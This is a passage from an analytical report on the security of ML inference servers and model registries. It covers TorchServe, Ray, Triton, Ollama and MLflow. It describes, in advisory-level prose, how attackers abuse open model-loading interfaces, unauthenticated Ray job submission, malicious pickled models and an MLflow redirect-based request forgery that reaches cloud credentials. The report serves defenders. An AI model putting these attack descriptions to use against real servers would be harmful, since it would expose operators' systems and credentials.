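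Documentation can also be inconsistent. Triton's quick-start instructions turn on explicit mode, but its deployment guide advises against using that mode unless it is needed. Someone could follow the instructions and never open the guide. Even someone who read the guide a few years ago might not have learned that model code runs without a sandbox, because an earlier edition had no section on it. PostgreSQL had a similar problem. In the mailing-list thread about the 2019 report, Lane wrote that there were "plenty of scattered warnings" but that he couldn't remember a specific statement of the security model.

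A survey of people who run inference servers would be better evidence. If many of them didn't know that a load request can run code, it would be hard to argue that the warnings are enough. Researchers could also look for servers that accept load requests but haven't loaded a new model since starting. If there were many, that would suggest that operators had copied a setting without deciding they needed it.

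### Private networks

The maintainers' argument also depends on strangers being unable to reach the loading interface. Internet scans and records of break-ins can test this. The evidence from Ray is discouraging. According to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, attackers had been exploiting Ray's missing authentication since September 2023, and researchers found hundreds of compromised clusters.

If hundreds of operators make the same mistake, Anyscale's instructions or defaults are probably part of the cause. Anyscale could fairly answer that those operators had ignored its instructions, but that would be a more convincing explanation if only a handful of servers were exposed.

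An attacker can also be inside a network that is closed to the internet, for example after breaking into another application in the same cluster. Incident reports of intruders moving from such an application to a loading interface would be evidence against the assumption, even if no outside scan could find the server.

NVIDIA now tells operators to treat values in a request as untrusted even when the caller has logged in, and to check them before using them to open files or contact other machines. This is sensible because a legitimate application may be passing on text from a stranger. A gateway that checks only callers' identities therefore can't provide the "trusted, validated requests" that NVIDIA describes elsewhere in the guide.

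Some maintainers have changed their software in response to these problems. PyTorch made TorchServe check tokens and disable model registration by default, partly to keep malicious code out of the server. Ray added optional token authentication in version 2.52.0. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) described it as a missing layer in Ray's security and said it would become the default in later releases. Ray's security documentation still tells operators to isolate their clusters and says that tokens do not replace isolation. The developers therefore still hold operators responsible for security, but accept that they need more help.

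### Who counts as trusted

Loading a model is most like installing software when a few administrators do it occasionally. The comparison is weaker on a platform where hundreds of customers upload models, or where a script promotes whichever model has the best score. An organisation could count how many people and automated jobs can load a model, and how often they load one from outside. High numbers would count against the assumption that loaders are few and trusted.

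TensorFlow's developers acknowledge that customers may share a server, and warn that any customer who supplies a model can run code on it. Ray's developers advise using separate clusters for work that needs isolation. Both approaches are workable, but separate clusters give up some of the savings that led people to share expensive GPUs.

A trustworthy employee can also load an untrustworthy model. PyTorch counts a model as untrusted if it was made by unknown developers or with data from unknown sources, and recommends running such models in a sandbox. Taken literally, this policy would have operators sandbox most large language models, including those from well-known companies, because their developers train them on text from all over the web. But PyTorch adds that trust is a matter of degree and that users must judge each case.

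It is difficult to judge whether a model is safe to load. TensorFlow's developers write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models, and they recommend sandboxing models that customers share. A company can let only a few careful engineers load models, but those engineers may still be unable to tell whether a model they choose is safe.

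## The view that an open loading interface is a product flaw

Most researchers who test inference servers agree with the developers that loading a model can run code, but disagree with them about who should keep strangers away from the loading interface. The researchers think a server should come with the interface turned off. If an operator turns it on, it should accept connections only from the same machine and require a login. They consider a server that ships with the interface open to be flawed, even if it works as documented.

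In his abstract for Hackfest, Amin calls the basic security settings of many inference servers "a relic from the past". One of his complaints is that servers open several ports by default, usually because they offer the same functions over both HTTP and gRPC. Kroll compares this to early versions of Apache Tomcat, which created security gaps by opening ports that most users never needed.

### Why defaults matter

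If loading models over the network is off by default, operators who need it will soon notice and can look up how to turn it on in a few minutes. Operators who don't need it have no reason to notice that it is on, so enabling it by default can leave their servers open for years.

Defaults also spread from one product to another, which Oligo Security calls the "power of the default". The company found that projects built on TorchServe, including KServe, MLflow and Kubeflow, had inherited TorchServe's weaknesses, as had container images from Amazon and Google. Someone who installs one of these products may not know that it contains TorchServe, and is unlikely to have read TorchServe's security policy.

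Developers sometimes leave out a login to save time. Kroll has some sympathy with this, because people judge inference servers by their speed and checking every request could slow them down. But that is mainly a reason not to check prediction requests. A server may answer thousands of those for every model it loads, and loading a large model is already slow, so few people would notice a check on load requests.

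Kroll also points out that GPUs make exposure more likely. The applications that need predictions often run on other, cheaper machines, so a developer may open the server to the network just to get everything working.

### ShellTorch

In July 2023, Oligo reported a group of TorchServe flaws, which it named ShellTorch, to the project's maintainers at Amazon and Meta. Its researchers had followed the official installation guide and kept the default settings, and the resulting server accepted management requests from any machine without a login.

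TorchServe's documentation incorrectly stated that only the local machine could reach the management port by default. A start-up script for the Docker version also printed the local address regardless of the actual setting, so operators who checked would have been falsely reassured.

The other main problem was that TorchServe downloaded models from any web address by default. Operators could restrict the addresses, but the documentation listed that setting under performance tuning, not security. With both defaults, a stranger could make the server download an archive from the stranger's website and run the handler inside it. CVE-2023-43654 covers the unrestricted download and has a severity score of 9.8.

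Oligo also found more ordinary bugs, such as unsafe parsing of workflow files, but an attacker didn't need them because the documented features were enough. Protect AI later found that the same was true of Triton.

Oligo found thousands of TorchServe servers by searching an index of internet-connected machines, and its own scan found tens of thousands of addresses. Some belonged to governments and very large companies. These figures are rough, and Oligo sells software that protects against such attacks. The search looked for a standard "method not allowed" reply, which identifies TorchServe but doesn't prove that a stranger could load a model. However, a server with the 2023 defaults had little to stop a stranger from doing so.

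TorchServe's maintainers fixed the parsing bug in August 2023 and released version 0.8.2 later that month with a warning about the default settings. Amazon updated its container images in September, and Meta closed the management port to other machines by default in October. But TorchServe still accepted downloads from any address unless the operator changed the setting.

### TorchServe changes its defaults

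Version 0.11.1, released on July 18, 2024, made most of the changes the researchers wanted. It introduced a default token check and a default block on registering models, both described in PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* and *Model API Control*. According to Kroll, it also blocks models from remote addresses until the operator lists the allowed addresses.

TorchServe's change is good evidence that safe defaults are practical. The server kept its features, and an operator can turn registration back on with one command-line option. The token check already existed as an optional plugin, so the developers mostly had to switch it on. Even so, the change came a year after Oligo's report.

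The new defaults don't show that the old ones were a vulnerability. Even Kroll, which welcomed the change, regarded the old behaviour as part of the design. The new defaults also don't protect servers that nobody has upgraded, or stop an employee with a valid token from loading a malicious model.

Repeating Oligo's search wouldn't show whether fewer TorchServe servers are now open to strangers, because a server with registration turned off answers a registration request with the same "method not allowed" message.

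### The dispute over Ray

The argument over Ray has been longer and more bitter. Users send Ray programs to run, called jobs, rather than models, so Anyscale couldn't remove code execution without removing Ray's main function.

In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox reported that anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard could submit a job without logging in. On a cloud cluster, an attacker could also obtain highly privileged credentials for the cloud account, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*.

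Anyscale closed the reports because it had intended Ray to work this way, according to SC Media's *New critical Ray AI framework vulnerability emerges*. Bishop Fox objected that Ray gave administrators no way to limit what each user could do. Even with Ray's certificate checks turned on, they couldn't give someone read-only access to the dashboard.

Ray's missing login received the identifier CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023. The official CVE record includes a severity score of 9.8 from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, but also a "disputed" tag. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. Two days after the CVE appeared, Anyscale promised to add a login in a future release, in the same post where it defended leaving one out.

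Attackers were already using the open interface. In March 2024, Oligo described a campaign it called ShadowRay, in which attackers took over Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported a new campaign that may have begun in September 2024 and was run by different attackers.

The attackers in the later campaign submitted jobs without logging in, then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster. They aimed to use only about 60% of the available processing power to make owners less likely to notice. They also used captured clusters to find more victims. One cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. Elsewhere, a server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and data.

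Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed". Despite two years of warnings, the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet had also grown, from the few thousand Oligo saw at the time of the first campaign to more than 200,000 by November 2025. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised. Some of the growth probably came from Ray's increasing popularity.

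### Ray gets a login

Ray 2.52.0 added an optional token check in November 2025. Saglam called the feature "opt-out" in Anyscale's announcement, but it was off by default.

The same version fixed a bug that made the advice about private networks look inadequate. Ray used a check on how browsers identified themselves to reject their requests, but the check didn't work for Firefox or Safari. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that a malicious website or advertisement could use a visitor's browser to reach Ray on the visitor's computer and run code there. A developer could therefore be attacked without exposing Ray to the internet. A required token would probably have prevented this, because the website wouldn't have known it.

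CISA added the bug, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies until August 20 to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "no authentication" as the default in May 2026. By November, Ray's documentation described a two-step change. Version 2.59 turns on token authentication when a script starts a new cluster on one machine, but someone who starts a cluster from the command line without creating a token first still gets an open cluster and a warning. From version 2.61, that cluster won't start unless the operator has explicitly disabled authentication. Everyone using a cluster shares the same token, so the token doesn't provide the read-only access that Bishop Fox wanted.

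### When designed behaviour gets a CVE

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign CVE numbers. If a developer objects to one, the CVE Program can have the entry rejected or mark it as disputed, as it did with Ray's missing login.

In November 2025, the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to a narrower complaint about Ray. *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* accepts that Ray runs code for its users and objects only that version 2.52.0 left the new token check off by default. VulnCheck rated the problem's severity 9.3 out of 10. Within a week, it had to withdraw the CVE number at the request of MITRE, which helps run the CVE Program.

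NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* gives two reasons for the rejection. The entry overlapped with the older disputed one, and it did not describe a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The second reason gives developers a strong case against any report about untrusted callers if they document that everyone who can reach the server is trusted.

By contrast, MLflow's loader-module feature received a CVE number at a time when MLflow's security policy did not cover untrusted models. The cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that a written security policy can matter as much as how dangerous the behaviour is.

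Another Ray report, in February 2026, was accepted without a dispute tag in the advisories. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting ray package, versions [,2.54.0)* (2026) describes how an attacker could delete jobs or shut down services without logging in. Ray's developers had tried to block requests like these from browsers, which distinguishes this report from the disputed one about submitting jobs without logging in. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), their check covered requests to add or change things but missed requests to delete them.

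Bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting vulnerabilities, usually make a similar distinction. If a developer decides that the reported behaviour is intentional, the researcher normally gets no reward, so researchers have more reason to look for coding mistakes than for dangerous defaults.

### What scanners miss

A scanner that relies on CVE databases can miss even a problem that has a CVE number. NVD keeps rejected entries but hides them from ordinary searches. Disputed entries remain visible, but OSV gives them a machine-readable label, so a scanner could leave them out.

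Lumelsky and Elbaz overstate the effect of the dispute when they write that it prevents code-scanning and configuration tools from detecting attacks on Ray. They acknowledge in the same post that tools can detect CVE-2023-48022, and both GitLab and Red Hat list it.

Version numbers may be a bigger problem. CISA's addition to the CVE record lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, but later versions also accepted jobs without a login by default. A scanner that used this list would miss clusters running those later versions. A scanner that flagged every version would also flag well-isolated clusters, and for years it could not have recommended a version with a safer default.

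Developers can reasonably reply that treating every dangerous feature as a vulnerability would make the real bugs harder to notice. A security team that receives hundreds of critical alerts it can't clear will probably start ignoring them. It might then miss CVE-2025-62593, a bug that attackers were exploiting and that an upgrade would fix. CISA could set a three-day deadline for that bug because agencies had a new version to install.

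This is a good argument against giving Ray a CVE for running code, but it is weaker against VulnCheck's complaint, which used an established category for insecure defaults. Developers can fix an insecure default without removing the feature, and Ray's later versions do so. A team with a well-isolated cluster would still have received an unnecessary alert, but it could have cleared it by upgrading.

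## The view that loaded models must be restricted or confined

The Ray dispute was about who should keep unauthorized users off a server. A third view is that keeping them out isn't enough, because a login requirement restricts who can load a model but not what the model's code can do afterwards.

A stronger login would not have prevented the theft of the hospital's passwords, because the data scientist who loaded the malicious transcription model was allowed to load models.

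Proponents of this third view agree with the server developers that a model is a program. *Spark ML Model Security*, part of the documentation for the widely used data-processing system Apache Spark, applies that premise to scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow. But malicious models are hard to detect, so even a careful operator will sometimes trust one. Proponents therefore think the server should limit the damage when that happens.

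How much this matters depends partly on how many models an organisation loads. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. One of these, which gave its author remote control of the victim's machine, had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it three days after upload. A platform whose customers load thousands of models from any source will probably encounter a malicious one, while a company that loads five well-known models a year probably never will.

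### Two ways to limit a model

A server can restrict the models it loads by accepting only those that contain no arbitrary code. Alternatively, it can confine a model by running its code with limited access to files, networks and other resources.

Under restriction, the hospital's server would refuse the model's handler and prepare the recordings with its own code. Confinement would let the handler run, but in a sandbox with no passwords or internet connection. The handler would still receive every recording and could change a dose in a doctor's notes. Restriction would prevent the handler from doing that, although the model's author could have trained the weights to make such errors.

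The hospital would still need architecture code, but it could review that code once and use it for many models instead of accepting new code with each one.

A server that restricts model loading will reject some harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a tool that tries to reduce these rejections by making a separate class allowlist for each kind of model. The tool analyses the source code of the library that produced the model, works out which functions loading requires, and blocks everything else. PyTorch's weights-only mode uses a much more general list.

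Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested the weights-only mode and PickleBall on 334 pickled models. Neither let a malicious model through, but the weights-only mode rejected 42.5% of the harmless models and PickleBall rejected 26.5%. These figures are a little unfair because they count as harmless 21 models that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, most of which only print a message. With the earlier labels, the figures fall to 37.8% and 20.5%. Some of the models that the weights-only mode rejected also contained a whole architecture, which it was not designed to load. An operator who turned on either restriction for a large collection of old pickled models would probably still get complaints about rejected harmless models.

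### How many models come with their own code

The best evidence on the drawbacks of restricting remote code comes from Siddiq and colleagues. They started with 15 model-sharing sites and kept the five that were public, that let outsiders examine every repository, and that allowed models to run custom code through standard loading functions.

They counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a file with a telltale name, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. They included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

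| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

A server that refused remote code could therefore still load models from about 98% of Hugging Face's repositories, if no other restriction applied. But the study doesn't weight repositories by use, so an experiment that nobody has ever downloaded counts as much as DeepSeek-R1. If the most popular new models tend to need custom code, a ban would affect far more than 1.74% of what people want to load.

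Other problems make the count too high. It includes any repository with an `__init__.py` file, which Python programmers put in many folders and often leave empty. It also includes repositories whose Python code is no longer needed, such as DeepSeek-R1's configuration class. OpenCSG's busiest month, August 2024, followed the launch of a feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites, so the totals probably count some models more than once.

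The number of new custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to Llama 4 and Qwen 3, which came out that month and which many people adapted. This is a guess based on timing, and at least one of their examples, the conversion of models to GGUF, doesn't fit it, because GGUF is a weights-only format that shouldn't need any Python. Growth wasn't steady either. In August 2025, which they call a secondary surge, there were only 1,258 new repositories.

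Someone could measure the cost more directly by taking the thousand most downloaded models, trying to load each with `trust_remote_code=False`, and counting the failures.

### Warnings are not malicious code

Siddiq and colleagues also looked for security problems in the custom code. Model repositories often contain training scripts and old files that never run during loading, so the researchers first excluded these. They started from the files that a loader imports and traced which functions could call which others. This reachability analysis kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. It may have missed some code, because a Python program's imports can be determined at runtime.

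Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep are static analysers, which search source code for risky patterns without running it. YARA looks for known malware signatures. Each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face.

Most of these warnings say little about whether a model is dangerous:

- About 78% of Bandit's warnings concerned `assert` statements, which programmers use to check that something is true before continuing.
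- More than 98% of CodeQL's concerned code that might reveal a secret through the time it takes to compare two values. Many may be false alarms, because "token" can mean a login secret but in a language model usually means a piece of text.
- About 83% of YARA's matches were for a 3D graphics file format.

Semgrep's warnings are more relevant, since most involve unpickling or `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. But a programmer can use `eval` carelessly without intending an attack. Siddiq and colleagues describe some of YARA's other matches as malicious code in their conclusion, although they write in their results section that the matches aren't clear evidence of malware.

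The study also used four malware scanners, which found nothing in the code that would run during loading. This isn't very reassuring, because those scanners mainly examine saved model files, not Python source. The study therefore doesn't provide a rate of malicious custom code. Ali and Case's figure of one in 2,600 is a better guide to how common attacks are, but it covers models of every kind, most of which have no custom code.

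### What the hubs check

Operators would have less need to restrict or confine models if the hubs made sure that custom code was safe. As of October 2025, according to Siddiq and colleagues, none of the five hubs had a comprehensive sandbox for it. Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically and gave some organisations a verified badge, which confirms only their identity. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution to its 16 repositories, which wouldn't be manageable on a hub with two million. The researchers found no documented automatic scanning on the other three hubs. They recommend that hubs sandbox untrusted code by default and check it more strictly at upload.

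They also read 612 posts, bug reports and proposed code changes about trust flags. Some developers thought that turning on `trust_remote_code` only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision. Developers who misunderstand the flag can't make a sensible decision about whether to turn it on for a model, which is a good reason for the server to impose its own limit.

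Other complaints show how restriction can go wrong. Some developers couldn't deploy a model because their hosting service wouldn't run remote code. Others didn't want to turn on the flag that allows remote code, so they copied a model's files by hand and edited them, or changed the library to get around the check. Unless they read those files carefully, they may have run the same code they were trying to avoid, and the next person to use it would no longer see the flag as a warning.

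The posts don't show how common any of this is. The researchers found them by searching for the flag names, so developers who had no trouble are mostly missing. Two researchers also agreed only moderately on which posts were relevant, and a senior colleague settled the differences.

### Would a ban hold up new architectures?

The main objection to restriction is that it delays the use of new architectures. If servers refused remote code, nobody could run a new architecture on them until a library such as transformers had added it and the operator had upgraded. Even a few weeks' delay could cost a company money if its competitors were already using the new model.

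Supporters of restriction can reply that the code should move into the library anyway, where several people will read it before anyone runs it. This is already happening for some models. DepScope, which lists changes between versions of transformers, records that the library's maintainers dropped remote code for LightGlue, an image-matching model, and told users to load the built-in version instead. Many of the developers in the posts that Siddiq and colleagues studied asked for the same change.

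A new modular design has also made it easier to add new architectures to the library (InfoQ, 2025). Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* explains that contributors can reuse existing parts, so they write, and reviewers read, much less code. According to Hugging Face, release-day support for models has become more common in the past couple of years.

Preparing the library code before launch is a good answer for a major new language model, because its developer has the staff to do it. Digregorio and colleagues note in their earlier study of model loading that only a few large vendors release such models and that most users only want to run them, so restricted formats may be less of a burden for these models.

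Relying on library maintainers to review model code works less well for a small research group with an unusual model. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* says that "a small team of maintainers and contributors" looks after transformers, with help from hundreds of volunteers. The team plans to keep supporting all new models, but it can't review tens of thousands of custom repositories, and many of those models will never have enough users to justify the work. Library reviewers also have to check that a model works and that its code is maintainable, so they may not be looking for a well-hidden attack.

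An operator that needs an unusual architecture can also review the code and install it as part of the server, for example as a vLLM plugin, instead of waiting for the library to support it. The operator then has to maintain the plugin, but nobody can change its code just by changing which model the server loads.

### How much a model needs to reach

Confinement lets a new architecture run on the day its author publishes it. It works well only if ordinary models need very little access to files and the network. If harmless models often contacted the internet or read files from all over the disk, any sandbox strict enough to be useful would break them.

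The 2026 study by Digregorio and colleagues suggests that ordinary models need very little from the operating system. The researchers recorded the system calls, or requests to the operating system, that models made while loading and while processing inputs. Using about 1,600 models, they listed between 4 and 21 expected actions for each combination of library and stage, such as loading a PyTorch model. Any other action, such as opening a network connection while loading a local file, counted as a violation.

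They then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and checked them against the lists. Only 23 files broke the rules, and manual inspection showed that all 23 were malicious. The lists also caught all 31 demonstration attacks the researchers tried, including four that used an undisclosed flaw. Because the lists describe only what a normal model does, the people writing them don't have to anticipate how an attacker will get code to run, as they would for a scanner that looks for known tricks.

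The result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the matter for inference servers. The researchers had to leave out almost 11,000 files that needed extra libraries, and those may be the models that behave most unusually. They tested model files, not repositories with custom Python, and in the large scan they only loaded the models without running them. Nobody checked the files that passed, so some malicious ones may have got through. Their tool also records violations without blocking them.

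A working server needs more permissions than a model file does, because it has to accept requests over the network, write logs and sometimes download new models. An operator who gives all of those permissions to the process that runs the model's code will have a much looser sandbox than the one in the study. To get close to the study's sandbox, the operator would have to run the model in a separate process that can do little except read its own files and exchange data with the server.

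If loaded models are not confined, one bad artifact can compromise a whole network. In July 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines, and the intruder then collected cloud credentials and entered several internal clusters. The attack began in a data pipeline, not an inference server, but the advice in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* applies to both: "isolate what executes code", and give it few permissions and short-lived credentials.

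## Whether attackers reach the interface and authentication stops them

A hostile model can do no harm until a server loads it. To get it loaded, an outside caller must find a loading interface that accepts outside connections, then get past its authentication, if it has any. Internet scans give some idea of how often the first step succeeds, but most count servers rather than loading interfaces.

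### How many servers are exposed

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) give the largest detailed count in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. They searched FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for the page titles, response headers and default ports of 15 AI tools, and had found 320,102 services by April 20, 2025. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, accounted for 155,423 of them, and vLLM for 6,077. The total also includes many services that aren't inference servers, such as 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which people use to write and run Python.

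In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found far fewer Ollama servers by scanning for them directly. They tried Ollama's default port on every public IPv4 address once a day for a year. The count was 10,473 servers on February 14, 2025, peaked at 16,821 that April, and was 16,059 on the last day, February 13, 2026.

The two studies' Ollama counts for April 2025 therefore differ by a factor of about nine. The search engine probably still listed many addresses where Ollama was no longer running. Over the whole year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses, but 26.4% appeared on only one day, and the median was five days. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports a count of 175,000 by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. That count probably also covers a longer period.

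The daily count is the better estimate of how many servers an attacker could reach at any one time. It is somewhat low because it leaves out servers on IPv6 addresses and other ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, based on scans of every port, found more than 25% of Ollama servers on ports other than the default.

Some of the servers may also be honeypots. The most common version in the year-long scan was 0.1.33, from 2024, the last version before Ollama fixed a well-known code-execution flaw. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that people install Ollama and then neglect it. But a researcher setting up a honeypot would also have good reason to choose that version.

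Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Two of the fastest-growing were Langflow, which is used to build AI workflows, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to language models. Neither is an inference server in the sense used here, so the figure is weak evidence of how often model loading is exposed.

Many people probably expose Ollama unintentionally. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine, but the standard Docker command opens the port on all of the machine's network addresses. Few operators update the software. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions older than the fixes for five known flaws, and at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. If TorchServe's operators behave similarly, the safer defaults in version 0.11.1 will have reached few of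 the servers that were already running.

### From an exposed server to an exposed loading interface

Anyone who can reach an Ollama server can usually manage its models, because Ollama has no built-in login and uses the same port for answering prompts and for downloading, creating, copying and deleting models.

Hou and colleagues tested a sample of 384 Ollama services. About 80% of the sample responded to at least one request, and two-thirds of the sample (256 services) responded to a request to download a model. Applying that two-thirds share to the last daily scan gives roughly 11,000 exposed loading interfaces.

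That estimate is very rough, since a response doesn't prove the server would have finished the download. Hou and colleagues got a version number from only 2.34% of their sample, while Xu and colleagues got one from at least 87% of servers every day. Either Hou's sample contained many dead or mislabelled services, or some of the test requests didn't work properly.

An exposed Ollama server is also less dangerous than an exposed TorchServe server with no token check. Ollama's models consist mainly of weights and settings, so downloading one doesn't normally run its author's code. A stranger could still delete models, replace them with altered ones, or exploit a bug in the software that reads them.

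By contrast, only 10 of the 362 vLLM services in the sample responded to any request, and neither of the two model-management endpoints the researchers tried returned a successful response. This fits with vLLM leaving runtime adapter loading off by default. On this evidence, most of the 6,077 exposed vLLM services didn't let strangers load anything, although the researchers identified them partly by page title, so the count may include other software.

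Triton, TorchServe, BentoML, KServe and MLflow were not among the 15 tools. Xu and colleagues also warn against applying their Ollama results to other servers, which have different defaults. These studies therefore provide no basis for estimating how many Triton servers accept load requests from the internet, which would be the most useful number for judging the danger Protect AI described.

### What attackers do with an open interface

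Researchers have recorded attackers using Ollama's loading interface, mainly for purposes other than loading models. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. In one of two campaigns, the attackers gave Ollama's download function an address they controlled to see whether the server would contact it. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reports the same technique over three weeks in spring 2026.

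These attackers wanted the server to send requests on their behalf, perhaps to machines they couldn't reach themselves. They could do this by asking it to download a model, because the server has to contact whatever location the caller chooses. An attacker can therefore benefit before the server has loaded anything, or even if it rejects the download.

Other attackers want computing power or passwords. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers installed cryptocurrency miners on several kinds of AI software and searched a gateway's memory for its master key. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers using other people's exposed models to run their own hacking agents.

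Honeypots are good evidence that attackers are attempting an attack, but they don't show how often it succeeds on real servers. They also attract only attacks on the software they imitate. The honeypots Wiz names include Ollama and LiteLLM but not Triton or TorchServe, so a lack of reported attacks on Triton's load endpoint is weak evidence that nobody is attacking it. The campaign against Ray is still the clearest documented case of attackers running code through a feature that worked as designed.

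### How attackers used MLflow to reach cloud credentials

The most serious recent attacks on a model registry exploited CVE-2026-64849, a server-side request forgery flaw in MLflow's tracking server. This type of flaw lets an attacker make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, which can include ones the attacker can't reach directly.

MLflow can use a webhook to send a message to a web address when something changes in the registry, such as when someone registers a new version. It also has an endpoint for testing webhooks. According to Rapid7 (2026), MLflow checked the webhook's original address but then followed redirects without checking where they led. It also looked up the host's name again after the check, so an attacker who controlled that name could point it to a different address in between.

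An attacker could therefore give MLflow a harmless-looking address on a website they controlled and have that site redirect MLflow to an internal address. The test endpoint returned the internal service's reply to the attacker.

The attackers' main target was the cloud metadata service. A program on a cloud machine can usually query this service for information about the machine, including temporary credentials for the cloud account. The service isn't reachable from the internet, but MLflow could reach it. An attacker's gain would depend on the permissions of those credentials and on whether the metadata service required a header that a forged request couldn't supply.

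SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that, according to the security company watchTowr, attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its CVE number. The CVE became public on August 17, 2026, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities that Wednesday. Federal agencies had two weeks to install the fix, version 3.15.0.

It isn't clear how many organisations lost credentials. watchTowr told Cyber Daily that its evidence came from honeypots, where attackers were trying to extract credentials and secrets. The attacks were real, but honeypots don't contain any real company's passwords.

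Early reports also described the flaw too broadly. SecurityWeek quoted watchTowr as saying that it affected every version before 3.15.0, but Rapid7 later limited it to versions from 3.3.0 onward. According to Rapid7, an attacker needed valid credentials unless the operator had left MLflow's login off. Login is off by default, so many servers would have been open to attackers without an account.

These attackers didn't need to load a model, but the credentials they wanted could have let them tamper with one. If the tracking server's cloud account can write to the artifact store, an outside caller who steals its credentials gains the access of an authorised loader.

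### Why localhost is not always out of reach

By default, TorchServe's HTTP interfaces listen only on localhost, an address (usually 127.0.0.1) that always refers to the machine a program is running on. With this setting, someone on another machine can't connect directly to the management port.

The localhost restriction may not cover every port, and it may not hold when the server runs in a container. Kroll notes that TorchServe's gRPC interfaces began listening only on localhost in version 0.11, later than the HTTP ones. PyTorch warns that TorchServe's Docker image exposes all of its ports to the host machine, and tells operators to map them to localhost or a specific address when starting the container.

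A port that listens only on localhost can still receive a forged request from another program on the same machine. Miggo, a security company, points out that the MLflow flaw could redirect a request to 127.0.0.1 as well as to the metadata service. Suppose a team runs MLflow, open to the internet, on the same machine as an old TorchServe server whose management port listens only on localhost. An attacker could use MLflow to send a request to that port, and it would arrive over an ordinary local connection.

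Such a request wouldn't necessarily load a model. The attacker often can't choose a forged request's method or contents, and a redirect can change the method, so the attacker may be able to list models but not register one. Sending a model's files in the load request, which Triton allows, would be especially hard this way because the attacker must control the entire request body.

Web browsers can cause a similar problem on a developer's computer, as the Ray flaw that affected Firefox and Safari users showed.

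Requiring a token helps in both cases because the program or website that forges the request normally doesn't have the token. Operators should therefore require one even for a management port that only the local machine can reach.

Fixing the program that forwards requests is also worthwhile, but MLflow needed several attempts. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), versions before 3.9.0 didn't check webhook addresses, so any logged-in user could make the server contact internal services. MLflow added more protection in 3.10.0, but attackers got around it with redirects. Version 3.15.0 instead checks the address at the other end of every connection after it opens, which should work however the request got there.

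vLLM can be used for request forgery by people who are allowed only to send prompts. Some models accept images or audio, and a user can supply a web address for vLLM to download them from. vLLM recommends listing the domains it may contact for this purpose and turning off redirects, which could otherwise lead to a domain that isn't on the list.

### TorchServe's tokens and Triton's shared secret

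TorchServe's token check requires different tokens for using a model and changing one. An application that needs predictions gets the inference token, and only the people or programs that register models need the management token. An attacker who breaks into a shop's website and copies its inference token can use it to request predictions but not to load a model archive.

That separation depends on the operator keeping the tokens apart. A developer who puts both in the website's settings file removes most of the benefit. The management token also covers every model on the server, so it isn't suited to letting a team replace only its own model.

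Triton Inference Server can require a shared secret for chosen parts of its interface. Its deployment guide suggests using this to restrict model loading and unloading. A caller must then send a particular name and value with each request to the restricted parts, and the operator can leave prediction requests open.

HTTP and gRPC have separate settings for protecting model loading, so an operator who protects it only over HTTP leaves it exposed over gRPC, unless gRPC is turned off. If a secret is sent over an unencrypted connection, anyone who can read the traffic can easily copy it. The guide recommends encrypting gRPC when no gateway protects the server, and it offers mutual SSL, which also requires the caller to present a certificate.

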